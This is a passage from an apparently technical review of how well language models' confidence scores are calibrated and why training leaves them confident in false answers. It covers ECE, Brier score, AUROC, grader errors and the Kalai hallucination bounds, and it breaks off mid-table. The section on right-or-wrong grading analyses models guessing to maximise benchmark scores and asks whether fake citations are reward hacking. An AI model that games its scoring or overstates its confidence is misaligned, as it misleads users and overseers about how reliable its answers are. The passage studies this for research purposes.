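The logarithmic score, also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, averages −ln s over the correct claims and −ln(1 − s) over the incorrect ones. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The penalty for a wrong claim is 3.0 at a score of 0.95, 4.6 at 0.99 and infinite at 1, while the squared penalty never exceeds 1. In the example, the 90 errors with scores above 0.9 account for almost half of the total. The logarithmic score is 0.553, slightly worse than the 0.545 obtained by giving every claim the same score. The squared penalty ranks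 these two sets of scores in the opposite order.

The infinite penalty is a problem when models state their own confidence, because models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro often report exactly 100%, and a single error among those answers would make the average penalty infinite. A tester can replace 100% with, say, 99.9%, but the result then depends heavily on that arbitrary choice.

### AUROC and the error rate at each level of coverage

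AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim in which the correct claim has the higher score, with ties counting half. The example has 765 × 235 = 179,775 such pairs. If all claims in a bin have the same score, the correct claim scores higher in 87,450 pairs and ties in 64,125, which gives an AUROC of 0.66. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged but make the scores badly calibrated.

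*Generating with Confidence* (2023) notes that AUROC values are hard to interpret. It also uses the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy changes as a system rejects more of its lowest-confidence answers. Plotting the error rate against coverage, the share of answers accepted, gives the same information. In the example, the error rate is 23.5 percent at full coverage, 18.8 percent at 85 percent coverage and 15 percent at 60 percent coverage. Reducing the error rate from 23.5 to 15 percent therefore means withholding 40 percent of the claims.

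| Measure | Original scores | 0.765 for every claim | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.08 | 0 | How far are the scores from the share correct, on average? |
| Brier score | 0.172 | 0.180 | How close are the scores to the outcomes? |
| Logarithmic score | 0.553 | 0.545 | How close are they if confident errors count very heavily? |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.50 | How often does a correct claim score higher than an error? |
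| Error rate at 60% coverage | 15% | 23.5% (random selection) | How many accepted claims are wrong if the system withholds 40%? |

### How bins and small samples distort ECE

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. The lowest bin in the example has a gap of zero. But suppose that 75 of its claims have a score of 0.4 and 60 percent of them are correct, while the other 75 have a score of 0.6 and 40 percent are correct. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives gaps of −0.2 and +0.2 and raises ECE from 0.08 to 0.11.

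In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. For any choice of bins, they can construct a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In practice, for an image classifier they had already recalibrated, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

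With limited data, fine bins make ECE too high. In each bin, the share of correct answers differs from the average score by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because ECE uses absolute values. In a perfectly calibrated bin of k answers with a score of p, the expected gap is about 0.8√(p(1 − p)/k). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model produces 200 answers with scores close to 0.8, and a tester divides them into ten bins of 20. The expected ECE is about 0.07, nearly as high as in the example. The three bins in the example are much larger, so chance alone would produce an ECE of only about 0.014 for them.

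Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in estimates of calibration error by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The standard method, which uses 15 bins of equal width, was more biased than using bins with equal numbers of predictions. Confidence scores tend to cluster near 1, which leaves very few predictions in most equal-width bins. They propose increasing the number of equal-count bins as long as the share of correct predictions does not fall from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies this method to language models.

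Even with the better method, the simulations required more than 10,000 samples to detect a calibration error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 samples, the error had to exceed 10 points for reliable detection. A difference between ECEs of 0.03 and 0.05 on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence about which of two models is better calibrated.

Stated confidence is easier to bin in one respect. If a model uses only 20 different values, each value can have its own bin, so errors at different scores can't cancel out within a bin. Bins for rare values will still have small samples.

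### Alternatives to binned ECE

No method can estimate calibration error accurately for every possible model without further assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that if the scores can take any value in an interval around c, every estimator of the mean squared calibration gap is wrong in some case by at least c(1 − c)/2 on average, however large the sample. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125. This is because an exact score may occur only once, and one outcome does not reveal a probability. Every method therefore has to assume that claims with similar scores are correct about equally often.

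Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, applies this assumption to neighbouring claims. One sorts the claims by score and computes

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − sᵢ)(cᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ₊₁)

If the scores are calibrated, the differences vary independently around zero and their products average zero. If scores near 0.95 are 0.10 too high, both differences average −0.10 and their product averages 0.01, the squared gap. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true mean squared gap, and computing it doesn't require choosing bins. But the guarantee that covers all models is loose. With 1,000 claims, it places the estimate within 0.097 of its expected value with 95 percent probability, a margin about 13 times the example's mean squared gap of 0.0076.

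In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) treat the measurement as a prediction problem. They use part of the data to learn whether scores of a given size are too high or too low. On the rest, they average s − c (score minus correctness) where the prediction is "too high" and c − s where it is "too low". For the 600 accepted claims, this gives 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. A wrong prediction can only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate is no higher than the true error. The same approach can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

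V-ECE was tested on 176 classifiers, with outcomes drawn from known probabilities. Most methods that used the same data for fitting and measurement overestimated the absolute calibration error in 69 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for the variants of V-ECE. Yet ordinary ECE with equal-sized bins was about as accurate overall as the default V-ECE. The classifiers worked with tabular data and most had small calibration errors, so the results may not apply to badly overconfident language models.

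Two other methods avoid fixed bins. Smooth ECE, described in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), averages over neighbouring scores and sets the width of the neighbourhood equal to the resulting error, so the tester has no setting to choose. Cutoff calibration error, from *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025), measures calibration over intervals of scores. This is closer to how a threshold works, because a threshold t accepts the claims with scores from t to 1.

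### Errors by automatic graders

None of these methods corrects for wrong grades. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automatic graders. Only 14 of the 61 compared the grades with human judgments. The most common grader was another language model. Others checked for an exact match with a reference answer or measured how much the wording overlapped with it.

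Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse how such errors affect calibration. Let a be the probability that a grader marks a wrong answer as correct, and b the probability that it marks a correct answer as correct. If the true share correct in a bin is m, the expected share of answers marked correct is

a + (b − a)m

Suppose the grader passes 10 percent of incorrect answers (a = 0.10) and 95 percent of correct ones (b = 0.95). It would then mark 82 percent of the 600 accepted claims as correct, when 85 percent are, and the gap would appear to be 0.13 instead of 0.10. The same grader would make perfectly calibrated scores of 0.95 look overconfident, because only 91 percent of those answers would pass. Grading more answers does not remove this bias, and a majority vote among several graders may not remove it either.

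If a and b are known, one can reverse the formula by subtracting a from the reported share and dividing by b − a. The correction assumes that, given the true answer, the grader's mistakes do not depend on the confidence score. Hanada and Futami also show how to estimate a and b without true labels, using the pattern of agreement among several graders. This requires the graders' mistakes to be independent, which is doubtful for language models that were trained on similar text and may share misconceptions.

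Grading errors affect AUROC differently. As Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, point out, errors unrelated to the confidence scores may pull AUROC towards 0.5 but do not favour any method. The size of the effect is easy to derive. If α is the share of wrong answers among those marked correct, and β the share of correct answers among those marked wrong, then

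measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(true AUROC − 0.5)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, a true AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.80 and one of 0.70 falls to 0.65, so the better method still scores higher, but by 0.15 instead of 0.20.

The ranking of confidence methods can change if the grader's errors are related to the confidence scores, for example because both depend on answer length. ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlapping wording, tends to give long answers lower marks even when they are correct. The product of token probabilities also tends to be lower for long answers, so it seems to predict correctness better than it does. Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods and found that counting the tokens in an answer was competitive under graders based on wording or on similarity between numerical representations of the texts. Token counting came last under language-model graders, which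 agreed best with people.

Ilia and Aziz found that changing the grader can greatly change how scores rank, even on short factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on a trivia dataset, stated confidence was the best of seven scores under human grading, with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 under automatic graders that agreed well with the human judge. Under the weaker graders, it fell by about 0.2, and the average rank of stated confidence was between fourth and fifth. For Qwen2.5 7B, the entropy over wordings ranked last under human grading, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the worst graders, its AUROC rose to 0.96 and it usually ranked first or second.

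Graders with similar overall accuracy still ranked the confidence scores differently. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether an automatic grader ranks the scores in the same order as a human grader, as well as how often it grades answers correctly. In their experiments, about 100 human judgments for each combination of model and dataset were enough to tell good graders from bad ones.

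### Test questions that differ from real use

Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. Guo and colleagues assume that the data for training, adjusting and testing a classifier come from the same distribution, but users' questions may come from a very different one.

Suppose that 500 of the 600 accepted claims in the example concern well-known topics and are correct 90 percent of the time, while 100 concern obscure topics and are correct 60 percent of the time. Together they give the observed 85 percent. If half of the accepted claims in real use concern obscure topics, only 75 percent will be correct. The gap then doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, even though the model and its average score of 0.95 are unchanged. The gap can also be smaller in real use than on a test, if the test's developers choose questions they know are difficult for models.

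Averaging over topics can hide a calibration gap. Suppose a model gives claims about medicine and geography the same score of 0.8, but is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography. The two errors can cancel, making the measured gap zero. Finer bins would not reveal this, because the scores are identical. The tester has to calculate the gap separately for each subject, which leaves fewer claims in each group. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Adding very easy and nearly impossible questions tends to raise it without making the scores better at finding errors on the questions where users need help.

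### The error rate above the threshold

Hu and colleagues report that no major model release since GPT-4 has explicitly evaluated calibration, and they want every benchmark to include measures such as ECE and the Brier score. That would be an improvement, but neither measure shows how many confident hallucinations a system would accept.

To see why, we can compare the model in the example with a second one that produces the same number of claims in each bin, with the same average scores.

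| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct, average score 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Share correct, average score 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Share correct, average score 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Confident hallucinations at t = 0.9 | 90 | 30 |

The two models have the same accuracy and ECE, and the second has a higher maximum calibration error. Yet a system that accepts claims scored above 0.9 would let through three times as many errors from the first. The second is poorly calibrated only on claims that the system withholds. AUROC would be higher for the second model, but it also counts comparisons between two withheld claims and does not give the error rate at any threshold.

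Confident hallucinations therefore need a separate measure, the share of accepted claims that are wrong. For the first model this is 90/600, or 15 percent. The tester should state the denominator, because the same 90 errors are 9 percent of all claims and 38 percent of all errors. The tester should also report coverage, since a system can reach an error rate of zero by accepting only a few easy claims. If the threshold may change later, the report should give the error rate at several thresholds.

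The error rate needs a confidence interval as well. With 90 errors in 600 independent claims, the 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 18 percent.

When errors are rare, a small test can miss them entirely. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n independent accepted claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.049, so a system that is wrong once in a hundred accepted claims would show no errors in about one such test in twenty. Finding no errors in 300 claims therefore shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 percent. In general, the 95 percent upper limit after n claims without an error is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 claims without an error.

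Each error that the tester finds raises the number of claims needed:

| Errors found | Accepted claims needed to show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

These numbers refer to accepted claims. At 60 percent coverage, a tester needs about 500 claims to get 300 accepted ones. If the threshold is so high that only 5 percent pass, the tester needs 6,000.

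The claims also have to be independent. Three hundred claims that repeat 30 facts in different words provide little more evidence than 30 claims, for which the upper limit on the error rate is about 10 percent. The tester also has to choose the threshold before looking at the grades. Someone who tries many thresholds and reports one with no errors has partly selected a lucky result and needs new questions to confirm it.

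Grading errors matter most when the true error rate is low. A grader that rejects 2 percent of correct claims would report about six errors in a set of 300 claims that are all correct. The automatic grader in *Generating with Confidence* was about 95 percent accurate in a human check, which is not accurate enough to establish an error rate of 1 percent. A person can review every accepted claim that the grader marks wrong, because there should be few of them. Finding the errors the grader missed takes more work, because the person must also check a large random sample of the claims it marked correct.

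## Why training leaves models confident in false answers

A model's false answers and its high confidence in them have partly different causes. A base model will make false claims even if its pretraining text contains no errors, but pretraining tends to keep its probabilities close to how often its answers are right. Post-training usually makes the answers more accurate but the probabilities too high. Its rewards favour settling on one answer, stating it without hedging, and guessing over abstaining.

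### Why writing valid text is harder than recognising it

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues explain the errors of base models by comparing two tasks: writing a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. A model that writes only valid texts has in effect ruled out all the invalid ones, so writing cannot be much easier than judging. Their theorem turns this idea into a lower limit on a model's error rate. It generalises the 2023 result by Kalai and Vempala and uses these quantities:

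- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set.
- p is the distribution of the text the model learns from. It contains no errors, so p(E) = 0.
- p̂ is the model's own distribution, and err = p̂(E) is the probability that a text it generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from p, and the other half are random members of E. The model accepts a text x as valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E|.
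- δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of accepted texts. It compares how often the model generates such texts with how often they occur in p.

The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose the texts state the birthdays of 1,000 people. For each person, one possible statement is true and 364 are false, and all the true statements are equally common in p. The training data covers 800 of the people. One model reproduces those 800 birthdays and spreads the remaining fifth of its probability evenly over all possible dates for the other 200 people. A second model writes only about those 800 people.

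| | Model that guesses | Model that writes only about the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| δ | 0 | 0.20 |
| Lower limit on err | 0.197 | None (below 0) |
| Actual err | 0.199 | 0 |

Both models misclassify the 200 true statements that were not in their training data. These are a tenth of the test, so err_iiv = 0.10. The model that guesses has an error rate almost exactly at the limit. The other makes no errors, but it writes about the 800 people more often than the source text does, and δ measures that difference.

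The proof divides texts by whether the model generates them with a probability above 1/|E|. Above this threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so these errors add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the mistakes are the valid texts the classifier rejects. Twice their share of the test is p(B), where B is the set of all rejected texts. The model generates texts in B with a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| here. Errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

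A model can therefore avoid errors on facts it cannot learn only if δ is large, but pretraining pushes δ toward zero. The pretraining loss is the logarithmic score from the previous section, applied to new text from the same source. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a common factor and rescaling the total to 1. They show that δ is the slope of the loss as this factor moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, a simple rescaling would improve the model's predictions, and training should make that adjustment. The model that writes only about 800 people gives a probability of zero to 200 true statements, so its loss is infinite.

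### Facts that appear only once

The bound is most informative for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model cannot deduce the birthday of someone who never appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr, to estimate how often a model will face such questions. This rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N.

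The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If an ecologist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Likewise, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20 percent of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once indicate how much is missing, though the model may well have memorised those facts.

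The full statement holds with 99 percent probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 0.20 and δ = 0, the lower limit is 0.18. With a million examples, the limit falls to about 0.08 because the sampling term is much larger.

The key step in the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, is to imagine choosing the correct answers to unseen questions after training. The timing makes no difference because the training data contained no information about those answers. The model can therefore do no better than chance in judging them, so on average half of its judgments will be wrong.

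The theorem assumes that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that the answer can be written only one way. It also assumes that the training data is error-free and that test questions come from the same distribution as that data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the data contains falsehoods or users ask different kinds of questions. Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem, because a well-fitted base model abstains as often as that answer appears in the data and guesses the rest of the time.

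Many hallucinations have other causes. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear several times, in catalogues, CVs and reference lists, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store much more than titles. Sometimes the model is unsuited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word contains one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

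### Experiments on the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 version of the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. This is consistent with the bound because the models' miscalibration as text generators also rose. It also shows that the singleton rate alone can greatly overstate the errors of a poorly calibrated generator.

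They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies and deliberately increased the miscalibration. In one run, where 27.65 percent of the facts appeared once, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times for the last third of training. The smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40 percent. Its accuracy on questions about specific facts stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have continued to improve it slowly.

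Miao and Kearns think that the repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so it produces doubtful ones less often. This resembles the model above that writes only about 800 people. But miscalibration does not automatically reduce errors, since the same late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. The experiments support the predicted link between rare facts and errors, though only in small models and artificial data. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the paper tests, were also its reviewers, so it had no independent review.

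### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The claim that calibrated models must hallucinate is about the text they generate. Trustworthy confidence scores can still help users reject false answers, as in the earlier example of an unknown birthday. Such scores would also help with an algorithm that Kalai and colleagues construct in their supplement, whose error rate almost equals the lower limit. The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data and picks a random date for each unseen birthday, so a calibrated score for its guesses would be far below any sensible threshold. The theorem therefore explains why models give false answers, but not why those answers get high confidence scores.

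Such a model could also replace all its guesses about unseen people with "I don't know". Its δ would then rise to about the singleton rate, which removes the lower limit on errors. The confidence scores for its remaining answers could still be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases to show that calibration error and hallucination can each occur without the other. A model that is always wrong but reports 0 percent confidence has no calibration error, while a model that is always right but reports 0 percent confidence never hallucinates and has the largest possible calibration error.

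*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a different argument to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. It defines a world by a function f that gives the single correct output for every input, and says a model hallucinates if its output ever differs from f's. The proof lists all models in a given class (h₀, h₁, h₂, …) and all possible inputs (s₀, s₁, s₂, …), then defines f so that f(sᵢ) differs from the output of hᵢ on sᵢ. Every model in the list is therefore wrong at least once, and a variation of the proof makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs. More training or a different architecture doesn't help, because the list can include every model at every stage of training.

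This proves that no model is right in every conceivable world. It does not give an error rate for the actual world, because Xu and colleagues construct the facts in the proof to contradict the models. They also name real tasks, such as listing every string of a given length, that take too long for any model with limited computing time. They acknowledge that a model that never answers does not hallucinate, and that their theorem does not apply to models with access to outside knowledge.

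Kalai and colleagues reply in their 2025 preprint that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is the system described earlier, which combines a calculator with a fixed database and otherwise abstains. They agree that some problems are too hard to compute, but treat "I don't know" as a valid response to those problems. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a system that refuses most questions still counts as a useful language model. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes the middle position that errors must occur on some inputs, but those inputs can be so rare that they hardly matter.

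However, a model that abstains to avoid false statements may also leave out valid ones. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

### Why base models are often well calibrated

The argument that pretraining keeps δ small applies in a stronger form to confidence in answers. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a base model that gives its most common answer to certain questions a probability of 70 percent, although that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Reducing the answer's probability on all such questions would lower the model's loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

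To make the adjustment, the model has to change the probability of its first word, so it must be able to predict, before writing anything, how its answers will divide between different meanings. It does not have to identify the correct answer. This prediction should be easy for a question about the capital of France and hard for a long calculation. The claim that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments is only partly proven, so it also depends on the experiments.

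Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question in two mathematics and two factual datasets, and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

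When base models reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one. This fits the theory, because a model cannot predict the result of a calculation it has yet to do. Training can therefore leave models underconfident as well as overconfident.

These findings concern agreement among samples. They do not imply that a base model can accurately state its confidence as a number when asked, and the base models tested by Zhang and colleagues did this poorly.

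### How post-training changes the probabilities

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is the two multiple-choice charts mentioned earlier, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, although OpenAI reports that post-training improved factuality.

The same training can make a model more accurate and worse calibrated. Suppose a base model answers the lighthouse question with 1874 in 60 percent of samples, 1878 in 30 percent and 1884 in 10 percent, and these percentages match how often each answer is right on questions of this kind. Its expected accuracy is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46 percent. If training gives one point for each correct answer, the best policy is to answer 1874 every time, which raises expected accuracy to 60 percent. But the model now gives 1874 a probability of 1, which leaves a calibration gap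 of 0.4. Semantic entropy also falls to zero, so a detector that looks for disagreement among samples no longer finds any.

Pretraining would penalise this change heavily because its logarithmic score is proper, unlike a reward for correct answers. Developers usually limit the change by penalising departures from the earlier model. With a penalty of strength β, the best new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is its expected reward. Even with this penalty, at β = 0.2 the probability of 1874 rises from 0.60 to 0.89, far above its 60 percent chance of being right.

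This explanation implies that the type of post-training matters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers with the same loss as pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the answers that people preferred in a set of pairs. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated, while the version that also had DPO was significantly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO had the worst calibration in its comparison.

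Outside researchers can make such comparisons only if a developer releases the base model, so most of the newer evidence comes from small open models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could produce answers with specified frequencies. It measured the distance between the target frequencies and the actual ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage of training, the distance grew each time:

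| Stage of OLMo-2 | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 0.442 |

The steady increase fits the idea that post-training concentrates probability on fewer answers. But supervised fine-tuning did almost as much damage as DPO, which the argument about proper scoring rules does not explain. A Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning also moved further from the targets. The test measures deliberate random sampling, so a model could fail it and still have well-calibrated confidence in facts. The results still suggest that a proper loss is not enough to preserve a base model's probabilities when the example answers differ from the pretraining text.

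Post-training can also make confidence depend more on the wording of a question. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual phrasings, and averaging over paraphrases did little to improve its calibration. The chat version's answers varied more between paraphrases.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format rather than from a lasting change in what the model can recognise. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in this format, where the model plays an assistant replying to a user. According to the summary in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. This difference is unjustified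 because the evidence for the answer is the same in both cases.

### Rewards for confident wording

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. If the reward model scores confident wording higher, training will encourage that wording whether or not the answer is right.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this preference. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers that expressed certainty and −1.86 for answers that expressed doubt. In the human judgments behind such rewards, people similarly tended to reject expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty. The easiest way to earn a high reward is therefore to state the answer plainly, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

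Reward models also favour answers that state high confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared how reward models rated the same answer with a high or a low confidence score attached. All the models tested rated the high-confidence version higher, though by different amounts. A proper scoring rule would favour high confidence only for answers that were likely to be right.

Models trained this way behaved as the rewards would suggest. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that models trained with human feedback consistently overstated their confidence across its datasets. Together, these results make the reward model's preference a likely cause, though neither comparison isolates it. The models tested are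 several generations old, and developers may have changed their reward models since.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models answer even when they have almost no information because of how developers evaluate them. Preferences for confident wording do not explain this behavior. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". For a model with confidence c in its best guess, the expected score is c points for answering and zero for abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365 of a point, so guessing is always the better strategy. If tests deducted L points for a wrong answer, answering would raise the expected score only when c was above L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the model should abstain when its confidence is below 50 percent.

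"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, grades conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while an otherwise fair answer with hallucinations could score a 5 or 6.

Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, show how much the choice of score can matter:

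| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Average score with no penalty | 0.160 | 0.206 |
| Average score with L = 1 | −0.048 | −0.562 |

The o4-mini model had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Its advantage came from guessing, since GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both models were told to give their best guess. If each error loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores far higher than o4-mini, though it would have done better by refusing every question.

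The same figures show a weakness in the argument. OpenAI released a model that declined 63 percent of the questions, even though declining lowered its accuracy, so benchmark scores evidently do not determine everything developers do. Kalai and colleagues' mathematical result is about the best strategy for maximising a score. How strongly that score shapes a real model depends on the rewards in its training and on how its developers choose between versions, which they rarely disclose in full.

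*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation, arguing that hallucination is a property of the architecture of generative models and will persist whatever the rewards. Kalai and colleagues agree that errors can arise without bad incentives, since their bound on pretraining involves no grading. But an architecture may prevent a model from knowing an answer without forcing it to give one, so the objection does not explain why two language models differ so much in how often they abstain.

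A more serious problem is the lack of direct evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not separate the two causes experimentally. It proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either, but an honest response would differ, so researchers could examine the effect of incentives while keeping the model's ability roughly constant.

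Binary grading also explains less about confidence scores than about abstention. A test that counts only correct answers gives a guess the same mark whether the model reports 5 percent or 95 percent confidence, so it does not directly push the reported number up. Rewards that favour a single answer better explain why token probabilities and agreement among samples are inflated, and reward models that give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence better explain why stated confidence is. A developer who stopped rewarding guesses might therefore get a model that abstains more often but is still overconfident in the answers it gives.

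## Errors that a model repeats with certainty

Training leaves many models overconfident. A confidence threshold can still catch wrong answers that score lower than right ones, but some score just as high. A model may give a false answer a probability close to 1, repeat it in every sample and output a stated confidence of 95 percent. Agreement among these three measures is weak evidence that the answer is right, because they all come from the same model. If one false answer dominates the model's predictions, all three can be high.

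### Three causes

Suppose a model gives 1874 as the year the Lindmoor lighthouse opened in all ten samples, when the correct year is 1878. It may have learned the wrong date from texts that copied a guidebook's misprint. Models can learn common misconceptions in the same way.

The model may instead have filled a gap in its training data by following a plausible pattern. If the data lacked a lighthouse's opening date but showed that the neighbouring lighthouses all opened in 1874, the model may assign most of the probability to that year. Without such a pattern, its guesses would probably vary from sample to sample.

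Finally, the model may be able to produce the right answer but fail to do so. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors in language models semantic illusions. If no rewording of the question produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a confabulation. This term is confusing because other researchers use it for answers that change from one attempt to the next.

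Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, classify errors by knowledge and certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A false answer given with high certainty counts as an uninformed guess whether the model learned the falsehood in training or made it up to fill a gap in what it learned. The model's answers alone may not show which happened, so a researcher would have to look for the false claim in the training data.

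### How to test whether a model knows an answer

Simhi and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times by sampling with moderate randomness. The researchers treated a question as known if all six answers matched the reference exactly, and as unknown if none did.

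They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some told the model to be truthful, some adopted a persona, and others resembled ordinary requests for help. One described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and contained deliberate spelling mistakes.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
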